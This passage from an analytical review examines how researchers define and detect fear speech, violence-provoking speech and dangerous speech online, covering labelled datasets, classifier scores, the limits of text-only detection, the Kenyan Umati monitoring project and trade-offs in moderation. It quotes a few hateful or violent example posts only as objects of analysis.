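Fear speech also appears outside private messaging. *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (Saha et al., 2023) studies it on Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and argues that heavy moderation of hate speech on the large platforms has encouraged people to use subtler techniques. The project's web page reports about 400,000 fear speech posts and more than 700,000 hate speech posts. That is too many to label by hand, so the totals presumably include a classifier's mistakes.

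According to *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026), the Gab study found that fear speech often reached more people and drew more engagement than hate speech. If so, fear speech spreads further than hate speech and is also harder to detect. The paper suggests that fear speech does well partly because it looks more civil and so escapes moderation, but Gab has too little moderation to be a good test of that explanation.

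Researchers disagree about what fear speech is. In *You are doomed!* (2024), Simon Greipl and colleagues built a classifier for Telegram posts by protest and extremist movements. They define fear speech as deliberately portraying an entity, such as a group or an institution, as inherently or imminently harmful. A post that presents a health ministry as a deadly threat could be fear speech under this definition but not under Buyse's.

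Shankaran and colleagues combine the two definitions and add that the speaker's primary aim must be to evoke fear or concern, often to influence attitudes or policy. They treat fear speech as a separate category from hate speech, pointing out that campaigns against smoking and drunk driving also use fear. Their definition is so broad that much fear speech has nothing to do with violence. It may also exclude some dangerous rumours because it depends on the speaker's aim. A parent who forwards a false rumour wants to protect children, and it is unclear whether that counts as a primary aim of evoking fear.

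The same researchers searched several disciplines for datasets that could help detect fear speech. They found 37, but only three works that studied fear speech explicitly. Most of the others label something related, such as appeals to fear in propaganda or news articles that present immigrants as a threat. Only 13 of the 37 came with annotation guidelines, and only 21 had a working download link. Twenty-three were in English and none was in Amharic or Burmese, although some of the best-known cases of online speech before mass violence come from Ethiopia and Myanmar.

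Keyword methods are a poor fit partly because they miss implied claims. In "Refugees are going to destroy our country again", an example from their paper, the word "again" implies that refugees have destroyed it before. The speaker does not have to argue for that claim, and a reader may accept it without noticing. Neither a lexicon nor a sentiment score would flag "again".

### Violence-provoking speech against Asians

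Researchers sometimes label calls for violence separately and then lose the distinction in training. The Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,655 posts, has one label for "human degradation" and another for "calls for violence". *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) merged these into a single "hate" label before training its classifiers.

In *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*, Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) treated hate speech and violence-provoking speech as separate categories and compared how well classifiers detect each. They define violence-provoking speech as speech that openly or implicitly promotes violence against members of a targeted community. For their annotation guidelines, they adapted the Dangerous Speech Project's practical guide to cover hostility against Asians during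 the COVID-19 pandemic, with advice from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism.

The team collected about 419,000 tweets that contained both a term related to COVID-19 and a term used against Asians. Few of these were likely to promote violence, so the researchers trained a preliminary classifier on 64 examples and drew 1,000 tweets at random from those it scored at 0.9 or higher. They then recruited 120 people in the United States and Canada who identified as Asian, expecting them to recognise coded insults that outsiders might miss. Each recruit had to label five practice tweets correctly before starting. Three people judged each tweet, answering one question about hate and another about violence.

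A majority considered 954 tweets hateful, and 246 of those violence-provoking as well. In some of the 246, the writer openly wishes to see people shot. Others are less direct, such as one saying that people "can't trust the asian spies here" because they had helped to spread the virus. That tweet doesn't call for any action, but it presents neighbours as traitors and a source of disease, which is consistent with the hallmarks of dangerous speech.

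The best hate classifier had a macro F1 of 0.89, and the best classifier for violence-provoking speech had 0.69. Verma and colleagues conclude that violence-provoking speech is harder to detect. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because they took most of the negative examples for both tasks from an earlier collection of tweets about Asians and COVID-19.

| | Hate | Violence-provoking speech |
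|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the category | 954 | 246 |
| Negative: hateful, with no vote for violence | none | 173 |
| Negative: no vote for hate | 44 | 44 |
| Negative: neutral or opposed to hate, from the earlier collection | 1,817 | 1,817 |
| Best macro F1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Almost 98% of the negatives in the hate task came from the earlier collection, while every hateful tweet came from the new one. The new tweets had also passed through a filter that favoured violent language. A classifier could therefore do well partly by learning how the two collections differ, so the 0.89 score may overstate how well it would recognise hate among tweets that were all collected the same way.

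The classifier had about a quarter as many positive examples of violence-provoking speech as of hate speech, and they made up 11% of the data instead of 34%. Either difference would tend to lower the score even if the two categories were equally hard to recognise. Training a hate classifier on only 246 hateful tweets could have tested for this effect, but the paper does not report such a test.

The macro F1 of 0.69 is also less impressive than it looks. The best model, RoBERTa-large, classified 86.9% of the tweets correctly, but flagging none of them would have been correct for 89.2%. The accuracy and macro F1 together imply an F1 of roughly 0.47 on the violence-provoking tweets. The test set was a fifth of the data and would include only about 49 such tweets, so a few different classifications could change the result noticeably.

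The classifier could tell violence-provoking tweets from neutral ones and from those that opposed hate, but its main difficulty was separating them from other hateful tweets. Verma and colleagues also trained a model to sort tweets into violence-provoking, hateful and other. Its macro F1 was 0.63, and most of its errors were confusions between the first two categories. This result supports their conclusion better than the gap between 0.89 and 0.69 does, because one model had to make both distinctions.

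Even that task left out the hardest cases. Verma and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as "not violence-provoking" only if none of the three annotators had voted for violence. Of the 954 hateful tweets, 246 had at least two votes for violence, 173 had none, and 535 had exactly one. The researchers excluded these 535, more than half of the hateful tweets, to avoid ambiguity. A platform could not exclude such posts, and a classifier would probably do worse on them than on the ones the researchers kept.

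So many split votes are also incompatible with the kappa of 0.66 that Verma and colleagues report for violence-provoking speech. If 535 of 1,000 tweets had one vote out of three, kappa could not exceed about 0.27, even if the annotators had been unanimous on all the others. Either one of the published figures is wrong or the researchers calculated agreement on something other than these votes. If the counts are right, people who had studied the same guidelines often disagreed about which hateful tweets promote violence.

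Verma and colleagues then looked for simple features that might separate the 246 violence-provoking tweets from the 173 that were only hateful. They compared sentiment scores from VADER and counts of emotional words and swear words from LIWC, which matches text against word lists. None of the differences was statistically significant. With samples this size, any difference larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation would have been significant, so the observed differences were too small to help a classifier much. All the tweets had already passed the filter for violent language, so the two groups might differ more in an ordinary sample.

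These annotation guidelines follow Benesch's more closely than those of any other project here, but the annotators judged tweets from the position of the people under attack. They could say whether a tweet was threatening to Asians and whether it used a coded insult. Whether it would lead other people to condone an attack depends on those people's beliefs, and the project did not survey them.

The data also cannot show whether violence-provoking speech is always hateful, as Verma and colleagues assume. Every tweet had to include a term used against Asians, and 95% of the 1,000 were hateful. A calm, false warning about a Chinese family down the road would probably not have entered the collection. The researchers note that they missed posts referring to Asians only as "they" or "them".

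### Communal violence in Bangla

In South Asia, communal violence means violence between religious, ethnic or other communities. Researchers have built several datasets to detect support for it in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. One of them, Vio-Lens, contains YouTube comments on nine violent incidents in the region, according to *Mavericks at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023). In the training data, about 15% of the comments are labeled "direct violence", 34% "passive violence" and 51% neither.

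The label "passive violence" mostly covers abuse, although its name suggests condoning an attack. *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023) describes it as derogatory language, abusive remarks or slang aimed at individuals or communities. One example comes close to justifying violence by saying that stealing votes is bound to lead to murder. Another only insults students and blames them for the deaths of innocent people. The published example of direct violence calls for a man to be burned to death in public as a warning to others, but it targets one supposed wrongdoer rather than a community.

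Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Violence*, labelled the target and the type of attack separately. Eight annotators with training in social science, supported by a linguist and a psychologist, worked through about 13,000 comments from social media. They recorded whether the hostility was religious, ethnic, based on another communal identity or not communal at all. They also recorded how the writer expressed it, and a comment could have more than one label:

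- **Derogation** includes slurs, insults and dehumanizing remarks.
- **Antipathy** includes hatred, claims of superiority and demands that people leave the country.
- **Prejudication** includes stereotypes, false accusations and excuses for mistreatment.
- **Repression** includes threats, incitement to harm, and appeals to God or the state to harm someone.

The scheme covers several hallmarks of dangerous speech, but no single label captures the whole concept. Derogation includes dehumanizing remarks, and prejudication includes false accusations and excuses for violence. Repression is the label closest to a call for violence, but it includes praying for someone's death as well as urging readers to kill. Separating communal from other hostility is useful because most of the hostile comments in this collection were not communal.

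Tasnim and colleagues fine-tuned BanglaBERT, a version of BERT for Bangla. Its macro F1 was 36.6% for classifying the type of identity alone and 18.5% for classifying the 16 combinations of identity and expression. Some combinations had very few examples. The whole collection contains only 62 comments about other communal identities, and the model identified none of those in the test set, which lowers the macro F1.

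The result for religious repression is more useful because that category comes closest to a call for violence against a religious group. Precision was 53.8% and recall was 19.5%, so the model missed about four out of five such comments. The model was a first attempt with little tuning, and a stronger one might do considerably better. *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context and Detect Bengali Communal Violent Text?* (2025) proposes training BanglaBERT further for this purpose and identifies sarcasm and subtle meanings as particular difficulties in Bangla.

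### Willingness, calls and approval in German tweets

GermEval 2026, the German competition whose insult and defamation task appeared earlier, had a separate task in which programs had to distinguish several ways violence can appear in a post. The organisers used tweets from a right-wing extremist network. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning program and gives the definitions and training data below. The examples are invented and concern a fire at a refugee hostel.

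| Label | Meaning | Example | Training tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | The writer is willing to use violence | "I'd burn the place down myself" | 74 |
| Call to violence | The writer urges others to use it | "Go and burn the place down" | 197 |
| Support | The writer approves of violence | "Good thing it burned" | 102 |
| Glorification | The writer presents violence as heroic | "Whoever lit that fire is a hero" | 27 |
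| Other | Another worrying reference to violence | "There will be more fires" | 130 |
| Nothing | No such reference | "The fire brigade has left" | 15,901 |

The winning program had a macro F1 of only 54.8%, compared with about 16% for a program that never flagged anything. It combined the votes of nine fine-tuned language models on each tweet. Because the violent categories were so small, Steigerwald and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to write more than 1,500 artificial tweets for training.

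Giving models the definitions in a prompt worked much worse than training them. In tests on the training data, the largest model, which has 128 billion weights, had a macro F1 of about 36% with a carefully optimised prompt and 59% after fine-tuning. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models. Prompting has worked better with a different definition and different material. Verma and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 agreed well with people about which posts by incels, an online community of men hostile to women, were violent.

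Scores on such small categories are unstable. When Steigerwald and colleagues tried other combinations of models, their score rose from 57% to 66% in their own tests but fell from 55% to 51% on the organisers' hidden tweets. If the hidden set had the same proportions as the training data, it contained only about seven tweets that glorified violence, and those seven determined a sixth of the final score.

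The same team reached a macro F1 of 89.6% on another GermEval task, finding tweets that call on readers to do something specific, such as attend a demonstration or hand out leaflets. That task had only two categories and many more examples, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, recognising that a writer wants readers to act is apparently easier than working out the writer's relation to violence. Approval of violence and calls for it can use similar words, as in "Good thing it burned" and "Go and burn the place down".

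These labels distinguish committing violence from condoning it better than the others do, but a tweet labelled "support" shows only that its author condones violence, not that it persuades anyone else to. The labels also apply when no group is targeted. A message that compares refugees to an infection without mentioning violence would be labelled "nothing", although it might do more to make violence seem acceptable than an open call for it.

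The tweets date from December 2014 to July 2016, which overlaps with the period Müller and Schwarz studied when they compared anti-refugee posts with attacks. The labels don't cover what happened after people read the tweets.

### How the labels compare

The table counts only the examples that people placed in each category. The scores come from tests with different categories and proportions, so a higher score does not mean a classifier is better at finding dangerous speech. The score for Garg and colleagues is the ranking measure described above, and the others are macro F1.

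| Study | What the label covers | Labelled examples | Best score | Fit with Benesch's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshehri and colleagues | Direct threats of physical harm | 1,375 tweets | 0.60 | Poor: the reader is usually the target, who need not represent a group |
| Saha and colleagues | Messages that instil fear of Muslims | 1,142 distinct messages | 0.71 | Partial: covers a group and an audience, but fear need not lead to violence |
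| Garg and colleagues | Sentences that provoke anger or action against Muslims | 3,077 sentences | 0.85 | Partial: calls to act include boycotts |
| Verma and colleagues | Promotion of violence against Asians | 246 tweets | 0.69 | Closest: but almost all the posts were hateful, and the targets judged them |
| Tasnim and colleagues | Four expressions of hostility, by type of identity | 517 comments with threats or incitement | 0.19 for 16 combinations | Partial: several hallmarks appear, spread over different labels |
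| Steigerwald and colleagues | Willingness, calls, approval, glorification and other references to violence | 530 tweets | 0.55 | Partial: separates calls from approval, but requires no target group and ignores fear |

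## Whether text alone can show that speech is dangerous

The classifiers built to find threats, fear speech and calls to violence all work from the words of a post. A short argument implies that this limits them, however good they become:

1. How dangerous a message is depends on the speaker, the audience, the context and the medium as well as the words.
2. Most classifiers receive only the words.
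3. The same words often occur in both harmless and dangerous circumstances.

Therefore, most classifiers cannot reliably separate dangerous speech from harmless speech.

The reasoning is sound, because a program that receives only text must give identical posts identical scores. Suppose a share *q* of the posts with a certain wording are dangerous. If the program flags them all, it is wrong about 1 − *q* of them, and if it flags none, it is wrong about *q*. At *q* = 30%, no text-only model can get more than 70% of these posts right. But if *q* is close to 0 or 1 for almost every wording, the limit hardly matters. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether the word "often" in the third premise is accurate.

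### One sentence from three people

During Kenya's election violence of 2007–08, radio broadcasts encouraged members of the Kalenjin ethnic group to "clear the weeds", meaning their Kikuyu neighbours, according to the Dangerous Speech Project. Suppose three people post "Tomorrow we clear the weeds". The first is joking with friends about an overgrown garden, the second leads a militia, and the third is a reporter captioning a video of the militia leader's speech.

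| | Joker | Militia leader | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Friends | Armed followers | Newspaper readers |
| Likely understanding | Gardening | An instruction to attack | News of a threat |
| Danger | None | High | Uncertain |
| Invented score from the text alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The reporter's post is hard to judge even for someone who knows all the circumstances, because it could warn the intended victims but could also spread the instruction to followers who missed the speech. Most reporters would add something like "he told the crowd", which would give a text classifier some evidence.

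Many people share messages without adding any words of their own. In November 2017 Donald Trump, then US president, retweeted videos from Jayda Fransen, deputy leader of the far-right group Britain First. The title of one falsely described it as showing a Muslim migrant beating up a Dutch boy. Fransen had 52,776 followers and Trump had more than 42 million. His retweets left the words unchanged but made the potential audience about 800 times as large and gave the message a president's endorsement.

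### What the words reveal

The hallmarks of dangerous speech recur across countries and centuries, so the text must carry some information about danger. A post that calls a minority vermin and tells readers to drive them out tonight is more likely to be dangerous than a post that does neither, whoever wrote it. Text can also reveal circumstances, for instance by naming a town or mentioning "my men". A text classifier can therefore do better than guessing. This is consistent with the first premise, which is only that other things matter too.

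Speech can have the hallmarks of dangerous speech without being dangerous. iHub's *Umati* (2013), a report by a Nairobi technology centre that monitored online speech before Kenya's 2013 election, describes a mother who tells her daughter to stop seeing a boy from another community and calls him an animal. The remark is almost certainly not dangerous, because the daughter will not attack the boy's community. The report also warns against dismissing an ugly insult because the speaker has little influence, since it can become extremely dangerous when an influential speaker repeats it to a vulnerable crowd.

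### Adding the conversation

The second premise describes how people usually build classifiers, but they don't have to be built that way. A platform can also give a classifier the rest of the thread, the account's history and recent news. Researchers have mostly added only the previous comment and measured whether the classifier gets better at detecting hate or toxicity.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of annotators judge the same 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. Only one group could see the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only by the group with context, and four only by the group without it. The researchers then trained several classifiers on a larger collection and found no evidence that context improved them.

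A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), offers the explanation that most posts mean the same thing with or without the previous comment, which hides any improvement on the rest. If context matters for 5% of posts, and a classifier goes from getting half of those right to all of them, its overall accuracy rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

Context matters more often in hostile conversations. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments in which at least one comment contained a term from a list of hate words. Annotators labelled each reply as hate, counter-speech (a reply that opposes hate) or neutral, and 38.3% of the labels changed when they could see the comment being answered. The reply "A brick is more effective" seemed neutral until they saw that the previous comment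 had proposed hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

Without the previous comment, annotators recognised only 26% of the counter-speech and labelled another 19% as hate. A platform that judges replies in isolation may therefore punish people for opposing hate. But different people labelled the replies with and without context, and some of them would have disagreed even with the same information. The 38.3% therefore overstates the effect of context by an unknown amount, as does the 5.2% on Wikipedia.

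Adding the previous comment raised the classifier's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.61, and from 0.61 to 0.64 with extra training data. These gains are small, given that more than a third of the human labels changed.

A more recent test suggests that some models make poor use of context. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four language models on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish comments. Adding the previous comment raised the best model's F1 on hateful replies from 0.65 to 0.67 but lowered another model's from 0.55 to 0.37. The models also classified whether each reply agreed with the previous comment, which is often impossible to know without reading that comment. Yet adding it raised the best model's F1 on this task only from 0.71 to 0.72, so the model was probably failing to use the information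 it contained.

Background knowledge can help too. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a note about the people, events and hidden meanings in each tweet from *Latent Hatred*. Adding the note to a classifier's input raised its macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.75, but two of the four methods of combining note and tweet lowered it to 0.71. Such a note might explain that "weeds" can mean an ethnic group, but Gemini also received only the text, so it could not tell the joker from the militia leader.

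None of these experiments varied the speaker or the audience. In them, one extra comment or a background note helped modestly in identifying hate and toxicity. They did not test how much a program could learn about danger from a speaker's following or a town's recent history, or how often the same words are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Researchers could measure the second by showing analysts the same posts with different speakers and audiences and counting how often their judgments change.

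### Intent is a different question

Platform rules often refer to the user's intent, as in Meta's exception for people who quote a slur to condemn it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviews whether researchers collect the information needed to apply such rules.

Of 42 papers that introduced datasets of abuse, 20 mentioned intent in the annotation process, 15 gave annotators any context, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Only three did all of these. A second search found 168 papers on detection methods. Only 16 methods used information about the user, such as a profile, and 10 used information about the post beyond its content. The most thorough models, in three papers, used six of the ten kinds of additional information the reviewers looked for. The second premise is therefore a fair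 description of published research up to early 2024, when the search ended. It may be less accurate for platforms' private systems.

Knowing more about users' intent would help a platform apply its hate speech rules but would help less with dangerous speech, because a sincere warning can be as dangerous as a malicious one. Wang and colleagues suggest asking users about their purpose before they post. The villager who warned about the families across the river might truthfully answer "to protect my neighbours", and the militia leader could give the same answer. The question might still make some people reconsider posting, which could be more useful than their answers.

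### People who graded speech by hand

The Umati project in Kenya shows what people can do with more context than a classifier usually gets. After the violence of 2007–08, iHub and the technology organisation Ushahidi wanted to find inflammatory speech before the next presidential election, in March 2013. The project, which Benesch advised, deliberately ignored intent because it aimed to prevent violence, not to prosecute anyone.

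The project began with five monitors. Four represented Kenya's largest ethnic groups and the fifth covered Swahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili and English. A sixth, from the Somali community, joined in February 2013. The monitors spent eight hours a day reading blogs, Facebook pages, tweets and comments on news sites. For each statement they selected, they filled in a form about the speaker, the audience, any call to action, any hallmarks and the response from other users.

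The monitors then scored the content and the speaker's influence from 1 to 3. iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) explains how these scores determined the grade:

| Content | Little influence | Some influence | A lot of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: barely inflammatory | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| 2: in between | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
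| 3: extremely inflammatory | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

A call to kill, beat or evict people always scored 3 for content, the highest score, so it counted as extremely dangerous whoever made it. A very influential speaker raised the grade by one step, but only for milder statements. A claim that another group seriously threatens the audience also scored 3. The villager's warning, which VADER scores as neutral, would therefore get the highest content score, but the monitors might not have selected it because they looked for statements that discriminated against a group.

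*Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections* (Benesch, 2014) reports that the monitors collected 5,683 examples in eight months. iHub puts the number at more than 7,000. About a quarter of the examples called for people to be killed, beaten or driven out because of their group.

The work was expensive and hard to do consistently, and iHub called it "more an art than an exact science". Monitors switched between four or five programs to record a single statement. The project had to replace or retrain them after three to five months, and it offered them free counselling because of what they had to read. When the team checked the results, it found several calls for forcible eviction graded as merely offensive, although the formula should have made that impossible.

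The team then tried to automate parts of it. One program gathered posts, and another, still unfinished in 2015, searched them for discriminatory words. iHub expected software to collect posts and details such as dates and names, but left people to identify the hallmarks and judge the speaker's influence. Benesch also recommended automating the broad search and leaving the finer evaluation to people. Language models could now answer many of the form's questions about wording, but they would still need outside information to determine whether a town's residents listen to the person posting.

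### A forecast that nobody can check

Even experienced monitors cannot check whether most of their danger grades are right. Each grade is a prediction of how other people will react to a message. Testing it would mean comparing the violence that followed the message with the violence that would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the average effect of a radio station by comparing many Rwandan villages, but nobody can do this for a single post.

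Kenya's 2013 election illustrates the difficulty of judging speech by what happened next. Umati had found many calls for violence, but the vote was largely peaceful, so a developer who labelled the statements by their outcome might mark nearly all of them harmless. The peaceful vote does not show that they were, because Kenyans had worked hard to prevent violence. Footballers, clergy and broadcasters appealed for calm, and news organisations played down attacks that killed at least 13 people on the coast the night before the vote. The International Criminal Court was also prosecuting three Kenyans over the earlier violence, which may have deterred others. Benesch concluded that nobody could accurately measure how much each effort contributed, so the outcome does not show that any particular response made the statements harmless either.

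When a platform deletes the posts it considers most dangerous, it also loses the chance to see what effects they would have had. It can observe outcomes only for posts it judged safe or failed to notice, so a classifier trained on those outcomes would learn little about the worst cases. The platform could fill this gap by leaving up a random sample of the posts it would normally delete, which might be acceptable for spam but not for calls to kill people.

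Developers therefore have to rely on human judgments. Verma and colleagues collected theirs from members of the targeted group, while Saha and colleagues surveyed an audience, but their sample was too small to support firm conclusions. A classifier trained on expert grades could still be useful, but its F1 score would measure how well it matches the experts' grades, not how well it predicts violence.

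### How likely is likely enough

A platform cannot wait for certainty, because leaving a post up is also a decision. Let *p* be the probability that a post is dangerous, *c₁* the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless post, and *c₂* the cost of missing a dangerous one. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c₁*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pc₂*. Flagging is the better choice when *pc₂* > (1 − *p*)*c₁*, which rearranges to:

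*p* > *c₁* / (*c₁* + *c₂*)

If missing a dangerous post is 50 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, a platform should flag a post once its probability of being dangerous reaches 1/51, or about 2%. Of the posts exactly at that threshold, 50 out of 51 would be harmless.

The formula holds only if flagging a dangerous post prevents all the harm. If flagging prevents only a share *r*, the threshold becomes *c₁* / (*c₁* + *rc₂*). At *r* = 20%, with *c₁* and *c₂* unchanged, the threshold rises to about 9%. People may already have copied the post or heard the rumour in the market, so a low *r* is often realistic.

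The formula also needs a true probability, and most classifier scores, including Perspective's, are not true probabilities. Developers normally correct scores by comparing them with outcomes, but that data is missing for dangerous speech. If the estimate is 2%, the true probability could be 0.2% or 10%, so the calculation is better for comparing policies than for setting an exact threshold.

Wrongly flagging speech can itself lead to violence. The Dangerous Speech Project argues that people who cannot express their grievances peacefully may be more likely to turn to violence. In December 2007, as Kenyan television showed confusion and dissent over the presidential result, the government ordered stations to stop broadcasting live. Benesch calls this disastrous and says fear and anger erupted almost immediately. The authorities had also just sworn in a president amid allegations of fraud, so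 it is hard to say how much the blackout contributed.

### Emergency measures

In a crisis, the same words become more likely to lead to violence. Suppose a sentence has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous in normal times, and an outbreak of fighting multiplies the odds by 10. The probability rises to about 4.8%, which is above the 2% threshold. This adjustment is practical because a platform can apply it to a whole region without knowing anything about individual speakers, but it raises the scores of jokers and reporters along with those of militia leaders.

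Some emergency measures do not depend on judging individual posts. After false rumours about kidnappers led to lynchings in India, WhatsApp limited users in India to forwarding a message to five people or groups, and users elsewhere to 20. The limit applies regardless of intent, so it slows false rumours that people forward because they believe them. It also slows corrections and true warnings.

Shutting down a whole forum is much more drastic. In January 2008 David Kobia closed Mashada, one of Kenya's oldest online forums, because newly hired moderators could not control the hateful and violent posts. This stopped incitement on the forum, but it also ended every other conversation there. Within days, Kobia opened a site called "I Have No Tribe", where Kenyans posted appeals for unity.

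Monitoring could help platforms decide when to introduce such measures. The Dangerous Speech Project suggests that a rise in the amount or severity of dangerous speech can be an early warning. A classifier that often misjudges individual posts might still detect a rise if its error rates stay the same. Those rates may change in a crisis, because a crisis also produces more news reports and condemnations that quote inflammatory language.

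It is hard to identify a trend even in Umati's careful records. iHub reported that the number of extremely dangerous statements fell between November 2012 and January 2013, while Benesch writes that in January the monitors found inflammatory speech increasing in amount and virulence. The two accounts may rest on different counts, but someone deciding whether to declare an emergency would have received conflicting reports.

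### Removing a post, slowing it or answering it

Weighing the expected harms also favours matching the response to the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a miss does 50 units of harm, wrongly removing a post does 1 and wrongly limiting its forwarding does 0.1. Suppose also that removal prevents 80% of the harm from a miss and the forwarding limit prevents 40%. The limit is then worth imposing once *p* exceeds 0.5%, but removal is better only above 4.3%. Between those figures, the platform should limit forwarding without removing the post. An imprecise classifier can therefore be useful for this even if nobody would trust it to delete posts.

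Penalties for speakers can also vary in severity. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission referred many cases of hate speech for prosecution, but by early 2014 none had gone through a full trial. The commission therefore sent private warning letters to public officials whose speech it considered hateful or dangerous. The letters focused on influential speakers without silencing them, but because they were secret, the public could not judge whether they were fair.

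Benesch and the Dangerous Speech Project oppose censorship by governments or companies as a way to prevent violence. They argue that most harmful content is ambiguous, that mistakes are inevitable when platforms handle billions of posts, and that software confuses hate speech with posts denouncing it. Deletion can also prevent a better response. In 2010 a group tried to place anti-Muslim advertisements on public transport in several American cities. The advertisements did not appear in Detroit, and attention there focused on their author as a victim of censorship. They did appear in New York, where residents spoke out against them and produced advertisements defending Muslims.

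Counter-speech does little harm when someone uses it by mistake, for example by posting a polite correction under a harmless post. It can also reach people who have already heard a rumour. During unrest in Mombasa after the death of the Muslim cleric Aboud Rogo, people tweeted that a church was burning. Someone posted a photograph of the undamaged church with the words "Stop the lies!" iHub says this helped to stop the rumour from spreading, but gives no measurement of the effect.

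Wider evidence for counter-speech is also limited. More than 83% of the statements that Umati collected came from Facebook and fewer than 5% from Twitter. Kenyans on Twitter often publicly ridiculed people who posted hateful messages, and some of those people retracted their messages or closed their accounts. The ridicule may have reduced hate speech on Twitter, but the two sites also had different users, and people on Facebook often thought that only friends would read their posts. Benesch thought the gap was too large for these differences to explain, but had not yet tested this.

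The case against removal is strongest for ambiguous messages that circulate months before any violence, when there is time to answer them and the words alone reveal little. It is much weaker for a post that tells people to burn a particular house tonight, because the meaning is usually clear from the text and a reply may come too late. The posts that Abrham Meareg says identified his father's neighbourhood in Ethiopia fall between these two examples. Their danger was not obvious from the text, but leaving them up with a correction would still have shown readers where to find him.
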